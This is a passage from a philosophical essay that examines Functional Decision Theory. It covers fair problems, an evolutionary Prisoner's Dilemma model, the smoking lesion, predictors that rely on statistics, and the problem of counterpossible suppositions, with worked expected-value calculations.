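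A defender of FDT can reasonably set such cases aside, but she already lets the problem vary with the agent when that favors FDT. In the twin Prisoner's Dilemma, Carl plays against another Carl and gets $1,000, while Fiona plays against another Fiona and gets $1,000,000. If Carl played against a Fiona who believed she was facing her own twin, he would defect and get $1,001,000.

Schwarz thinks that the notion of a fair problem, in which the outcome "depends" only on the agent's behaviour, is tailored to FDT. If "depends" means that the behaviour is evidence of the outcome, EDT will often do better than FDT. Causalists will say that Newcomb's problem is not fair, because the outcome also depends on what is in the opaque box, which the agent cannot control. Schwarz can "vaguely see" a reading on which FDT agents do better in the long run in many fair problems, though not all, but he sees no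 independent reason to adopt it.

He is right that the definition isn't neutral. Saying that Newcomb's problem depends only on what the agent does assumes that the prediction depends on it too, which Carl denies. The restriction is still useful, since nearly everyone can agree to ignore a predictor who fines people for the decision theory they hold. *Contra Heighn Contra Me Contra Heighn Contra Me Contra Functional Decision Theory* goes further and accepts that being rational sometimes isn't beneficial in a world rigged against rational agents.

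### A simulated population

*Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* tests the theories with a computer model in which successful agents multiply. In its example settings, random pairs from a population of 10,000 play a game for 100 rounds. The program then copies 1% of the agents, with high scorers more likely to be picked, and removes 1%, with low scorers more likely to go. It also gives 0.1% of the agents a new type at random.

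One of the games is a Prisoner's Dilemma. Each player gets 7 if both cooperate and 4 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 10 and the other gets 1. The population starts with equal numbers of Defectors, Cooperators and FDT agents. Defectors stand in for CDT agents, who would always defect in a single Prisoner's Dilemma. Before choosing, each player gets a signal of the opponent's type. The signal is right 90% of the time, and when it is wrong, it is equally likely to show either of the two remaining types.

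The paper reports that FDT performs well, and a hand calculation from its payoffs suggests why. An FDT agent should cooperate when the signal indicates that her opponent follows FDT, because the opponent is probably reasoning the same way, and should defect otherwise. These choices give the following average scores in the first generation.

| | Against a Defector | Against a Cooperator | Against an FDT agent | Overall |
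|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defector | 4 | 10 | 4.3 | 6.1 |
| Cooperator | 1 | 7 | 1.3 | 3.1 |
| FDT agent | 3.85 | 9.85 | 6.7 | 6.8 |

FDT agents do slightly worse than Defectors against the other two types, because they sometimes cooperate by mistake, but they make up for this when they meet each other. If the Cooperators died out, FDT agents would stay ahead of Defectors only while FDT agents were more than about 6% of the population, so a lone FDT agent among Defectors would do worse than the Defectors.

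The model measures average success in a population of selfish agents, and Schwarz already grants that FDT often improves this. The game also favors FDT because its signal reveals a player's type, not what she is about to do. FDT agents can therefore cooperate with each other and exploit Cooperators, who behave better than they do. By Yudkowsky and Soares's own informal standard, that is hardly a fair problem. The game also has no impostors. One who gave off the FDT signal 90% of the time and always defected would average 9.4 against FDT agents.

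Schwarz's alternative would struggle here too. A CDT agent who cared as much about her opponent's score as her own would always cooperate, and would do as badly as the Cooperators. To compete, she would have to reserve her concern for opponents who seemed likely to return it.

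## The smoking lesion and the predictor who only knows statistics

When Fiona imagines a different output, she changes some of the things that correlate with her choice and leaves the rest alone. She changes her twin's move and a good predictor's forecast, but not the colour of a calculator in Tokyo. Many cases are harder to decide than these, and so far Fiona has been given a graph that already shows which things to change.

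The usual test case is the smoking lesion problem, which Yudkowsky and Soares take from Brian Skyrms. It is set in an imaginary world where smoking does not cause lung cancer. Some people have a lesion in an artery that makes them love smoking and gives 99% of them a fatal lung cancer. Of the people without the lesion, 1% get the cancer. The agent must decide whether to smoke without knowing whether she has the lesion. Smoking is worth $1,000 to her, even if she dies soon, and not dying of cancer is worth $1,000,000.

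### Newcomb's problem with new names

Gibbard and Harper noticed that one can turn Newcomb's problem into this one just by renaming its parts.

| Newcomb's problem | Smoking lesion |
|---|---|
| Predisposition to take one box | No lesion |
| Predisposition to take both boxes | Lesion |
| Forecast of one-boxing | No cancer |
| Forecast of two-boxing | Cancer |
| Box B is full | The agent lives |
| Box B is empty | The agent dies |
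| One-boxing | Refraining |
| Two-boxing | Smoking |

Eve can reuse her old probabilities. Refraining is worth $990,000 to her and smoking $11,000, so she refrains, though the tickle defence can lead her to smoke. Carl can reuse his causal graph. Smoking does not cause cancer in that graph, so he gains $1,000 by smoking, whatever his chance of having the lesion. Gibbard and Harper concluded that a consistent agent must either take one box and refrain, like Eve, or take both boxes and smoke, like Carl.

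Yudkowsky and Soares want an agent who takes one box and smokes. To show that the two problems differ, they borrow an argument from Yudkowsky's 2010 paper. Suppose somebody offers Carl a contract that binds him to take one box, starting before the predictor makes her forecast. He would gladly sign it, because it would probably get him the million. But he would turn down a contract that bound him not to smoke, even if it started before any cancer spread, because it would deprive him of a pleasure without protecting him from anything.

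### Fiona's new graph

Fiona cannot reuse her graph. In Newcomb's problem it has an arrow from her output to the prediction, but no arrow should run from her output to the cancer. The lesion also changes what she wants, so Yudkowsky and Soares give her two possible utility functions. With the lesion, she values smoking at $1,000. Without it, she values smoking at −$1. Her decision function takes her goals as an input, so it has one output for each case, and the lesion determines which of them controls her body:

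output if she likes smoking → act ← output if she dislikes smoking

act ← lesion → cancer

Consider the Fiona who likes smoking, although she has no way of knowing that she does. Let p be her probability of having the lesion, and let q be her probability that she would smoke if she disliked it. If her output is "smoke", she can expect

p × ($10,000 + $1,000) + (1 − p) × ($990,000 + q × $1,000)

If it is "refrain", she can expect

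p × $10,000 + (1 − p) × ($990,000 + q × $1,000)

The $10,000 comes from the 1% chance of survival with the lesion, and the $990,000 from the 99% chance without it. The last part is the same in both lines because her other output determines what she does if she has no lesion. So smoking is better by p × $1,000, or $200 if p is 20%, and she smokes.

A Fiona without the lesion does the same calculation with −$1 in place of $1,000, and refrains. So the correct value of q is 0, and the Fionas who smoke are exactly those with the lesion. A Fiona who finds herself lighting a cigarette can infer that she will very probably die of cancer. She smokes anyway, because nothing she could choose would remove the lesion.

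Bentham's Bulldog claims that people who follow EDT do best here because they smoke less and so are healthier on average. This would be true only if people with the lesion were less likely to follow EDT. If 200 of 1,000 Eves and 200 of 1,000 Fionas have the lesion, about 206 people in each group die of cancer, and the 200 Fionas who smoke are $1,000 better off than the Eves who have the lesion and abstain. MacAskill similarly writes that he would hope his daughter followed EDT if she might have a gene that causes cancer. A reader replied that once she is born, her decision theory doesn't affect her genes.

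Despite this, Yudkowsky and Soares call the problem "badly confused" and recommend that philosophers abandon it. They agree with Eells that it is contrived to make an agent choose without knowing her own desires. They also think the problem is unfair to Eve. If everyone around her follows EDT, nobody smokes, so smoking cannot be correlated with the lesion and her statistics are false. For them to be true, she would have to live, without knowing it, among people who decide differently from her. Yudkowsky and Soares deserve credit for these criticisms, but their abstract still lists the problem among FDT's successes.

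### The predictor who reads passports

According to Yudkowsky and Soares, the predictor differs from the lesion because she builds an accurate model of the agent and reasons about what the agent will do. MacAskill objects that a predictor need not do this. She might go by nationality, if Scots tend to take one box and English people tend to take both. She might know how the agent has behaved before, or she might have painted box A green because green is the agent's favourite colour and the agent can hardly resist it. She only has to do a little better than chance to create a Newcomb problem. MacAskill thinks that most ways of predicting people are like these, and that FDT, on its most natural reading, treats them all as mere correlation. Fiona would then take both boxes in most Newcomb problems, although the appeal of one-boxing was supposed to motivate her theory.

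*Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems* (2025) suggests that predicting a calculator's answer seems to require knowing what function the calculator implements. MacAskill is right that this is too strong. Someone who saw the calculator display 76 for 34 + 42 yesterday can predict its answer to the same sum today without knowing any arithmetic.

But MacAskill's nationality case is less like Newcomb's problem than it looks. Suppose half the choosers are Scots, and the predictor fills box B for every Scot and nobody else, and is right about 90% of people. If Eve knows this method and her own nationality, she takes both boxes too. If she is English, she knows that box B is empty, so taking only that box would give her no evidence that it holds a million. Several of MacAskill's readers made this point and thought two-boxing was plainly right.

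Eve and Fiona disagree only if they lack some information. Suppose the agent grew up abroad and does not know which country she comes from. Eve then takes one box, because one-boxing is evidence that she is Scottish. She values that choice at $900,000, compared with $101,000 for taking both. Fiona takes both. Scottish and English Fionas reason alike, so a Fiona's nationality is no evidence of what she will do. They average $501,000 if they all take both boxes and $500,000 if they all take one. Carl would also refuse a contract to take one box, however early it took effect, because it would not change his nationality. By the standards that Yudkowsky and Soares use elsewhere, then, this case should be treated like the smoking lesion.

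Suppose instead that Fiona knows the predictor's record but not the method behind it. Let d be the increase in the probability that box B is full if Fiona's output is "one-box" rather than "two-box". One-boxing gains her d × $1,000,000 on average and costs her $1,000, so she takes one box whenever d is above 0.1%. If the predictor models her with 99% accuracy, d is 98%, whereas d is 0 if the predictor reads passports. If she thinks there is a 1% chance that the predictor is modelling her this accurately, d is about 1%, and she still takes one box. She takes both only if she is almost certain that nobody is modelling her. Most versions of Newcomb's problem don't specify the predictor's method, so MacAskill overstates how often she would take both.

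Demski suggested to MacAskill that FDT's defenders could accept two-boxing against predictors of this sort. MacAskill answered that FDT would then lose much of its motivation, since the case for one-boxing never seemed to depend on whether the predictor was running a simulation. A 2021 reply, *A Defense of Functional Decision Theory*, says that the original motivation doesn't matter so long as FDT gets each case right. At least one argument for one-boxing also does depend on the predictor's method. The argument about committing to one box, which appealed to the one-boxers in Schwarz's class, fails if the predictor looks only at passports.

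Demski has some sympathy for MacAskill's worry. He thinks FDT probably does take both boxes more often than one would like, but he also doubts that one should always take one box against very weak prediction methods. He distinguishes problems in which the choice is evidence about the forecast from problems in which the forecast depends on the decision function. With transparent boxes, the forecast depends on the decision function but the choice gives no evidence about the forecast, so he expects the reverse to happen in other problems.

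He adds that nationality may not be a pure case. Suppose 10% of Scots heard a certain fairy tale as children, and a Scottish agent takes both boxes partly because she was one of them. When she imagines taking one box, perhaps she should imagine the others who heard it doing the same. If 55% of Scots take both boxes, that switch would reverse the majority and therefore the forecast, but if 80% do, the forecast would stay the same.

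It is harder to say whether a prediction based on an agent's past behaviour depends on her decision function. Her earlier choices also came from that function, though on other inputs, so they might have been different if she were going to choose differently now. Death's appointment book raises the same question. Soares and Levinstein count a reliable book as depending on the traveller's decision function. But a clerk could compile a fairly reliable book from travellers' nationalities, and Soares and Levinstein presumably wouldn't say the same of that book.

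### Where the advice flips

MacAskill also argues that there is no sharp line between a lesion and a predictor. Suppose some physical condition makes people likely to take one box and also directly causes money to be in their opaque box. FDT recommends taking both boxes. Now suppose someone checks people for the condition and puts money in the opaque boxes of those who have it. MacAskill expects FDT's defenders to recommend one-boxing here, because somebody is now making predictions, and he finds it arbitrary that adding a go-between should matter so much.

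FDT's defenders don't have to accept this. *A Defense of Functional Decision Theory* argues that the go-between makes no difference, because her forecast still doesn't depend on the agent's decision function. Vaniver, a commenter who worked at MIRI, expected the same result from the simplest graph he could draw. On this view, Fiona should treat the go-between like the passport reader and take both boxes.

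MacAskill's other version is more difficult. He imagines the condition gradually becoming more complicated until it closely resembles a predictor at work. It might start as a lesion, then become a patch of tissue that responds to a few of the agent's habits, then one that registers which arguments persuade her, and finally one that goes through her whole deliberation in advance. Fiona takes both boxes at the start of this series and one box at the end, so a tiny physical change somewhere in between has to reverse her choice. The 2021 reply repeats that only subjunctive dependence matters, however much or little the process resembles an agent. But then dependence has to begin somewhere in the series, and we still don't know where.

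Demski and Vaniver both reply that every decision theory gives advice that can flip after a small change. Vaniver gives the example of a traveller choosing between two hotels, who will switch at some point if the price of the more expensive one gradually falls. Demski thinks CDT's advice can flip in the same way, since a small adjustment to a coin that selects between two causal structures can reverse it.

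The hotel seems harmless because the two hotels are equally good at the point where the traveller switches. Whether Fiona's case is like this depends on d:

| d | How much better one-boxing is |
|---|---|
| 0 | −$1,000 |
| 0.05% | −$500 |
| 0.1% | $0 |
| 1% | $9,000 |
| 98% | $979,000 |

If dependence comes in degrees, d can climb slowly through the series, and Fiona switches to one-boxing at 0.1%, where the two choices are worth the same. But if an arrow is either there or not, d jumps from 0 to 98% at a single step, and one-boxing goes from $1,000 worse than two-boxing to $979,000 better. The hotel example has no such jump, and MacAskill would be right to find this one implausible.

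Yudkowsky and Soares say that if the predictor's model is imperfect, the link between prediction and act is weaker but still exists, just as one calculator remains a good guide to another even though a cosmic ray might cause an error in either. This covers a machine that computes the right function and sometimes fails. But a process in the middle of MacAskill's series may work perfectly and compute something else, such as which arguments the agent finds persuasive. To find d for that process, Fiona has to know how likely its result would be to change if her output changed.

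She can't get this from statistics. Bentham's Bulldog considers letting her ask what she would expect the world to be like if she learned that her algorithm had a certain output. That turns FDT into a version of EDT that chooses without updating, and the smoking lesion problem returns, because learning that her algorithm outputs "smoke" would be bad news about the lesion. She might count only what she would learn about other algorithms. But we can imagine an algorithm that scans people for the lesion, damages the health of those who have it and makes them more likely to smoke. She would again refrain from smoking for no good reason.

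He also describes two predictors whose forecasts always agree. The opaque box now holds $3,000 or nothing, and the other box holds $1,000. One predictor checks for a gene that goes with two-boxing in 99.9% of cases. The other simulates the agent and is wrong only about people whose gene is misleading. Fiona takes both boxes when the gene reader makes the forecast, but only the opaque box when the simulator does. Bentham's Bulldog thinks it obvious that the method should not matter if the forecasts are always the same. If both predictors sent in their forecasts and the first to arrive determined the money, surely nobody should care which arrived first.

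The stipulation is harder to satisfy than it looks. Fiona chooses differently in the two cases, so the same gene cannot match her choice in both. The 99.9% must therefore describe other people, as Eve's statistics about smokers do. The race involves only one choice, so a critic could stipulate that every Fiona happens to have the gene that matches it. She would still treat the two forecasts differently, because in her hypotheticals the simulator's forecast changes with her choice and the gene does not. Carl similarly distinguishes between two thermometers that have always agreed, because he knows he could warm just one of them in his hand. But he can try this and see the readings differ, whereas Fiona never sees the two forecasts disagree about her.

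### Computing the same function

MacAskill used his foreign calculator, which reverses every sign, to argue that what Fiona should do depends on how we interpret the predictor's simulation.

MacAskill's conclusion does not follow from reversed signs. Suppose the simulation prints "two" when Fiona would take one box, and "one" when she would take both. We can say it computes her function in an odd notation or computes the opposite function. Either way, a predictor who is right 99% of the time must fill box B when the simulation prints "two". If Fiona's output were "two-box", the simulation would print "one" and the box would probably be empty. So Fiona should take one box on both interpretations. One of MacAskill's readers made much the same point with a simulation that answers in French.

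*A Defense of Functional Decision Theory* instead holds that the calculators run different algorithms that share the part that works out the sum, and that the foreign one then performs an extra step. This may be true of some calculators, but an engineer could build one that produces negative sums without a separate step for the sign. MacAskill could also ask what any internal part "really" computes.

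His more serious point is that one process may run very many algorithms at once, which would put too many arrows in Fiona's graph. Most theories of physical computation require only some mapping from the physical states of a process to the steps of a computation, and there are very many such mappings.

A defender's best reply is to require that a single mapping work for every input. A sign with "7336" painted on it matches a working calculator's answer to 6288 + 1048, but not its answers to sums with different totals. Someone could match a year of share prices, after the fact, to the steps of Fiona's reasoning about boxes, but the same mapping would fail if she had been reasoning about umbrellas. The foreign calculator meets the requirement because one rule, "reverse the sign", works for every sum.

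This requirement also helps with a puzzle from Bentham's Bulldog. Someone is psychologically identical to you until the two of you play a Prisoner's Dilemma, in which she defects. If you defect too, you were running the same algorithm, so you should have cooperated. If you cooperate, you were running different ones, so you should have defected. The puzzle assumes that whether the algorithms are the same depends on this one choice. If it instead depends on what each of you would do across all inputs, a single slip need not make them different, just as a calculator struck by a cosmic ray is still an adding machine. The account then needs a way to distinguish a slip from a difference in function.

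To give Fiona her graph, the account also needs a measure of similarity that yields d, because a predictor who is right 99% of the time does not compute exactly Fiona's function. Bentham's Bulldog asks whether a change in his algorithm would change his brother's, or whether a change in Claude Opus 4.6's would change Claude Opus 4.7's. He adds that the measure cannot count irrelevant likenesses, such as a shared sense of humour, and cannot just count how often two agents decide alike. That leaves how each agent reasons from considerations to conclusions, which seems the right thing to compare. But if we describe that reasoning coarsely, everyone who maximizes expected utility runs the same algorithm, and if we describe it finely, no predictor's notes ever match the agent. The account needs a reason for choosing a level of detail other than that it makes Fiona take one box.

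*Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* (2026) grants that FDT is under-defined and proposes building fully defined variants that do what FDT was meant to do. A variant's definition can stipulate which forecasts count, but a critic may then ask why an agent should follow that rule.

Demski thinks we need facts about which computations are taking place in an organism anyway, because whether it is suffering depends on them. MacAskill could avoid this conclusion by rejecting that view of the mind. Demski also points out that Bayesians already let the agent's probabilities be subjective, and suggests that the arrows in her graph could be subjective too. A commenter on *Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems* likewise places subjunctive dependence "in the map, and not the territory".

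Subjective probabilities are respectable partly because evidence can correct them, so subjective arrows would need a similar check. In Demski's example, a robot repeatedly plays the Prisoner's Dilemma against an exact simulation of itself. It may more easily infer that it controls the copy's moves than discover that the copy runs on a separate computer. A robot that varied its choices against a passport reader would find that the money stayed the same. Such experiments could distinguish many predictors from many lesions without any definition of "the same function". But Demski warns that ordinary methods of testing causes would find these arrows only by accident, with no principle behind them. The robot's input also changes every round, because it remembers the earlier rounds. Fiona needs to know what the predictor would have forecast if her function had returned a different output for her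 actual input, but the function always returns the same output for that input.

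## A sum with a false answer: what would the predictor have said?

A mathematical function always returns the same output for the same input, just as 6288 + 1048 always equals 7336. So if Fiona's decision function outputs "one-box" in Newcomb's problem, there is no possible world in which it outputs "two-box" for that input. To evaluate any option she doesn't end up taking, Fiona therefore has to suppose something mathematically false and work out what else would be different.

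A counterpossible is a conditional whose supposition is impossible. If the supposition contradicts logic or mathematics, as Fiona's does, people also call the conditional a logical counterfactual. Yudkowsky and Soares describe the lack of a satisfactory account of counterpossibles as FDT's main drawback compared with CDT. Their critics think FDT can't give any advice without such an account.

### The operator and the graph

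Ideally, Yudkowsky and Soares would like an operator, true(...), that takes a logical or mathematical sentence and revises the agent's probabilities to represent a scenario in which the sentence is true. For example,

P(Riemann | true(not twin primes))

might be the agent's probability that the Riemann hypothesis would hold if the twin prime conjecture were false. (Both are claims about prime numbers that nobody had proved or refuted when they wrote.) With this operator, FDT would need only the agent's beliefs and observations:

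FDT*(P, x) = argmaxₐ E(V | true("FDT(P, x)" = a))

Yudkowsky and Soares say it isn't clear how to define the operator, but that they don't have to. CDT takes a causal graph as an input, so FDT can take a graph, G, that covers logical and mathematical dependence as well as causes. They can then reuse Pearl's do(...), which is why Fiona's formula contains both do(...) and G.

In Newcomb's problem, the graph has an arrow from Fiona's output to the prediction and a rule that the two match with 99% probability. Her real output is "one-box". When she evaluates "two-box", she follows the arrow and concludes that the predictor would have predicted "two-box" with 99% probability.

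In this calculation, Fiona reads off what the predictor's reasoning would have produced from an arrow that Yudkowsky and Soares drew by hand, instead of working it out. If we erase the arrow and keep the chance of a full box at 99%, as it is for her real output, the same formula favours taking both boxes.

| Fiona's graph | One-boxing | Two-boxing | Her choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrow from her output to the prediction | $990,000 | $11,000 | One box |
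| No such arrow | $990,000 | $991,000 | Both boxes |

We can't use the predictor's record to determine which graph is right, because it covers only outputs that people's functions actually had. Yudkowsky and Soares justify the arrow by saying that an error-free prediction has to match the act. That may be a good reason, but Fiona needs it before she can apply the formula.

The variant in which an agent imagines having a different decision function, which Yudkowsky and Soares call FDT′, has the same difficulty. The agent considers how well she would do if she ran each function in a set of candidates, and copies the best. Her own function, d, does the searching and is not in the set.

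Suppose the set contains only "always one-box" and "always two-box". If the agent imagines running another function while the predictor's forecast about d stays the same, "always two-box" looks $1,000 better than "always one-box", as two-boxing does to Carl. So d copies "always two-box", the predictor foresees this, and the agent probably leaves with $1,000.

To do better, she must also imagine a different forecast. But if the predictor worked out what d returns, the forecast could differ only if d returned something else, and what d returns is a mathematical fact.

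### A promissory note

Yudkowsky and Soares call the missing account of these suppositions an open problem. In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, MacAskill answers that the problem is much deeper, because without the account we can't tell what FDT recommends even in its core examples. He calls FDT "not a new decision theory so much as a promissory note". Bentham's Bulldog agrees that this is more than a detail, since FDT needs such a supposition to reach a verdict in any case.

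This charge is too strong if it means that FDT has no content. Given a graph, FDT gives exact advice, which often differs from that of CDT and EDT. In some cases the graph also seems obvious. Soares and Levinstein say that all instances of the same function must move in "subjunctive lock-step", whatever the right theory of logical counterfactuals turns out to be. If we accept this, Fiona knows what to suppose about an exact twin.

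Soares and Levinstein's reason for setting the missing theory aside is doubtful even for one of their own examples, Andy Egan's Psychopath Button. They thought it was clear, in every problem they discussed, what depends on the agent's algorithm. In Egan's problem, an agent can press a button that kills all psychopaths. She would like to live in a world without them, but she is quite confident that only a psychopath would press it, and she would much rather live among psychopaths than die.

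Soares and Levinstein admit that FDT can model this case in several ways. They choose a graph in which Fiona's output affects whether she is a psychopath, because they hold that psychopaths just are people who would act in certain ways. Fiona then doesn't press the button, because pressing it would make her one of the people it kills. In a footnote, they mention an alternative in which psychopathy doesn't depend on her algorithm but partly determines what she does.

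The choice of graph can reverse the advice. Suppose that a world without psychopaths is worth 100 to Fiona, dying is worth −1,000 and refraining is worth 0. If her output determines whether she is a psychopath, pressing is worth −1,000. If her chance of being a psychopath stays at 1% whatever her output, pressing is worth

0.99 × 100 − 0.01 × 1,000 = 89

and she should press.

Demski, replying to MacAskill, says that the vagueness was partly deliberate. As he understands it, FDT was an umbrella term for a family of theories, and updateless decision theory is a more concrete member. He considers updateless decision theory well defined for one-player games, where it needs no logical counterfactuals. This works for the transparent boxes if the description of the game already specifies which forecast goes with which policy. But writing that description requires the same judgement as drawing Fiona's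 arrow. Demski also says that this version of the theory does not deal with several players or with uncertainty about logic.

### What follows from a falsehood

Schwarz complained in his referee report that we have no good models for supposing impossible propositions. Mathematics is the obvious place to look for one, since mathematicians often suppose falsehoods in order to refute them. To prove there is no largest prime, a mathematician supposes there is one, multiplies all the primes together and adds 1. Dividing the result by any of those primes leaves a remainder of 1, so it would have to be a new prime, larger than the largest. In such proofs, mathematicians accept "if A were true, B would be true" whenever B follows from A, even if B is a contradiction.

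By this standard, Fiona's supposition is useless, because everything follows from a mathematical falsehood. If her function returned "two-box", box B would be empty, but it would also contain a million dollars and, in Schwarz's example, a round square.

The graph blocks these inferences, since an intervention recomputes only what lies downstream. But someone has to decide which inferences to block, and this is difficult even for a simple sum. Suppose 6288 + 1048 were 7337, not 7336. Someone adding in columns begins with 8 + 8 = 16, so perhaps 8 + 8 would be 17. But then 28 + 18 would be 47 instead of 46, and countless other sums would change too.

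A second calculator might start at 6288 and count up by ones, 1,048 times, without ever adding 8 and 8. If 8 + 8 had a different sum but the rest of arithmetic stayed the same, this machine would still display 7336. To make both machines display 7337, we have to change the total without changing the steps, so each machine would perform every step correctly and finish with a number that those steps don't produce.

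A predictor may likewise reach her forecast by a different method from the one Fiona uses to decide, and Bentham's Bulldog thinks she probably does. He denies that there is any fact about what the predictor's algorithm would return in the impossible world where Fiona's returned something else, and concludes that FDT gives no answer unless the predictor runs an exact simulation. The two calculators at least compute the same sum, which gives us some reason to imagine both displays changing together. It is harder to say what a predictor computes if she is right about Fiona only 99% of the time.

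When MacAskill tries to imagine the closest world in which 6288 + 1048 is not 7336, he imagines one without atoms or electrons. He reasons that the laws of nature rely on mathematics, and that in such a world either mathematics as a whole is radically different or every mathematical proposition is true. If worlds where FDT has a different output are like this too, they contain nothing of value, and Fiona has no reason to prefer one to another.

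Fiona's defenders can answer that her graph has no arrow from her output to the laws of physics. That gives the result they want, but it is hard to find a principle that justifies leaving the arrow out. A calculator's display depends on how electrons behave in its circuits, yet the false sum would have to change the display without changing that behavior.

### Incoherent probabilities

Schwarz also doubts that Fiona would still have proper probabilities after such a supposition. A probability function must give probability 1 to anything that follows from statements with probability 1. Fiona should presumably stay certain of elementary arithmetic, since otherwise she couldn't add up her winnings. But elementary arithmetic entails that her function returns "one-box". So if she supposes that it returns "two-box", she gives probability 1 to the axioms of arithmetic and probability 0 to something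 that follows from them.

This problem doesn't arise in the small graph for Newcomb's problem, which has nodes for the output, the act, the prediction and the contents of box B. After an intervention, the probabilities at each node still add up to 100%. They are coherent because the graph leaves out the arithmetic that determines Fiona's output. But Yudkowsky and Soares want her model to include variables for the outputs of many mathematical functions, and they say a real agent's model would have a variable for each of her beliefs. In such a model, the axioms would have to change along with her output, or she would be incoherent.

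The dispute matters for a theorem that Yudkowsky and Soares borrow from James Joyce. A representation theorem shows that if an agent's preferences satisfy certain conditions, she behaves as though she were maximizing expected utility. Such theorems let philosophers defend expected utility without relying on intuitions about cases like Newcomb's problem and blackmail. Joyce's 1999 theorem covers both EDT and CDT, which he says agree about how to value prospects and differ only about the "epistemic perspective" from which an agent should evaluate her acts. Yudkowsky and Soares say that FDT just supplies another perspective, so the theorem covers it too.

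Schwarz replies that FDT conflicts with the first two points in the statement of the theorem. Joyce assumes that a supposition keeps the agent's probabilities coherent, and that when she supposes she performs an act, she is certain that she performs it. But in mechanical blackmail with an error rate of 0.09%, if Fiona supposes that her output for "letter" is "refuse", she almost certainly gets no letter. The chance that she gets one and refuses to pay is only 0.09%.

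Fiona's defenders could meet the condition about acts by counting outputs as the options, since when Fiona supposes that her function returns "refuse", she is certain that it does. But this doesn't restore coherence, because the supposed output still contradicts arithmetic. Someone might prove a similar theorem for graphs that leave arithmetic out, but Yudkowsky and Soares argue only by analogy with CDT. Schwarz acknowledges that FDT doesn't need a representation theorem to be worth discussing, but he objects that they claim to have one already.

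### Other problems and other times

Suppose FDT recommends one act in problem P and another in problem P′. If Fiona imagines a different output for P, should she hold her output for P′ fixed? Schwarz points out that if she shouldn't, FDT will sometimes recommend an act because of the advantages of a different act in a different problem.

Yudkowsky and Soares seem to want both answers. With transparent boxes, Fiona varies her output for "full" and holds her output for "empty" fixed. But near the end of their paper, they describe an agent who values getting fit at $1,000,000 and gains $1,000 each time she skips the gym. Getting fit takes a few dozen trips. Suppose she needs 30. If she expects to skip the rest and holds those choices fixed, going today costs her $1,000 and gains her nothing. If all 30 choices change together, going every time is worth $1,000,000 and skipping every time is worth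 $30,000.

Yudkowsky and Soares say that Fiona goes to the gym. If today's decision doesn't differ in any relevant way from later ones, she should assume she will choose the same way each time. This is attractive advice, but the later decisions have different inputs. Next week she will remember having gone and have fewer trips left. She therefore needs a rule for which differences are relevant, and the formula doesn't contain one.

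Schwarz adds that philosophers best understand suppositions about a particular event at a particular time. If we suppose that somebody struck a match at noon, we can keep the morning as it was and let the afternoon change. When we suppose that a mathematical function has a different output, there is no such time after which to let things change. If FDT recommended two-boxing, everyone who had ever followed it in Newcomb's problem would have taken both boxes, including people whose choices may have shaped the world Fiona lives in. Her graph contains only one chooser and one predictor, so it doesn't show how that history would change.

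### Trivial truths and impossible worlds

The orthodox view in philosophy is that all counterpossibles are true. On Lewis's standard account, "if A were so, B would be so" is true when B holds in the closest possible worlds where A holds. If A holds in no possible world, then no possible world has A without B, so the conditional is true.

Williamson, in *Counterpossibles in Semantics and Metaphysics*, considers the claims that if whales were fish, their behaviour would be different, and that if whales were fish, their behaviour would be just as it is. On the orthodox view both are true, even though they look like alternatives, because whales are by nature mammals and presumably could not have been fish. Williamson defends this view and blames apparent counterexamples on a mental shortcut for judging conditionals, which is normally reliable but goes wrong here.

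If Fiona's conditionals worked this way, FDT would break down. Soares and Levinstein weight each state of the world by the probability of the conditional "if my algorithm returned a, that state would obtain". Suppose Fiona knows that her real output is "one-box". The conditionals about one-boxing are ordinary ones, and one-boxing is worth $990,000. But every conditional about two-boxing is true. It is true that box B would be full and also true that it would be empty, so each state gets a weight of 1. Two-boxing is then worth

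1 × $1,001,000 + 1 × $1,000 = $1,002,000

and she should take both boxes. If her real output is "two-box", the same method values two-boxing at $11,000 and one-boxing at $1,000,000. Whichever option she really takes, the other one looks better.

Other philosophers think that some counterpossibles are false. Berto and colleagues, in *Williamson on Counterpossibles*, call them nonvacuists and sketch a nonvacuist theory that uses impossible worlds. In an impossible world, a false sum can be true without everything else being true, so one of the two claims about whales can be true and the other false.

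We then need to know which impossible worlds are closest to ours. According to *How Close Are Impossible Worlds?*, few philosophers have attempted a detailed account of closeness, and one such account, by Berit Brogaard and Joe Salerno, has a counterintuitive result. Fiona needs an account of closeness to compare two impossible worlds. In one, her function returns "two-box" both in her head and in the predictor's simulation. In the other, it returns "two-box" in her head but "one-box" in the simulation. The mismatched world arguably differs less from ours, because the prediction and the contents of box B stay the same. The lock-step principle excludes that world, but we would have to build the principle into our measure of closeness.

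Yudkowsky and Soares could answer that they are not offering a theory of English conditionals, since they treat Fiona's hypotheticals as notes on scratch paper and not as possible worlds. This fairly answers the view that all counterpossibles are trivially true, but Fiona still needs a reason to write "box B is probably empty" rather than "box B is probably full".

### Unproved conjectures

Yudkowsky and Soares think the difficulty is technical rather than philosophical. They point out that mathematicians reason comfortably about what would be true if the twin prime conjecture were false, even though either the conjecture or its negation is probably a contradiction.

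But these mathematicians don't know whether the conjecture is true. Suppose one of them thinks it has a 10% chance of being false. To find the probability of another claim if the conjecture is false, she divides the probability that the conjecture is false and the claim is true by 0.1. If she later proves the conjecture, the same calculation becomes 0 divided by 0, which is undefined. Some theorists allow probabilities conditional on something already ruled out, but even if she does too, she needs another way to work out what they are.

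In another example, Yudkowsky and Soares say that elliptic curves should have different properties if Fermat's Last Theorem were false. Kenneth Ribet in effect showed this in the 1980s, when he proved that any counterexample to the theorem would give rise to an elliptic curve that lacks a property called modularity. In the 1990s, Andrew Wiles, with help from Richard Taylor, proved that all curves of the relevant kind are modular, so there is no counterexample. Someone who supposes today that Fermat's theorem is false can use Ribet's result to infer that the curve isn't modular, or Wiles's result to infer that it is. To get only the first answer, she has to set Wiles's result aside, which isn't part of the supposition.

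Fiona may be more like a mathematician with an open conjecture, because she hasn't finished deliberating and so may not know her output. This is probably the best reading of the reply. But Yudkowsky and Soares also say that Fiona is almost certain she will take one box. And if she relies on her remaining uncertainty, she is asking what she would expect if she learned that her output was "two-box". That question is about evidence, and it brings back the trouble with the smoking lesion. In a footnote, they say that some functional decision theorists hope for an evidential version of this kind, but that nobody has formally defined probabilities conditional on false logical sentences.

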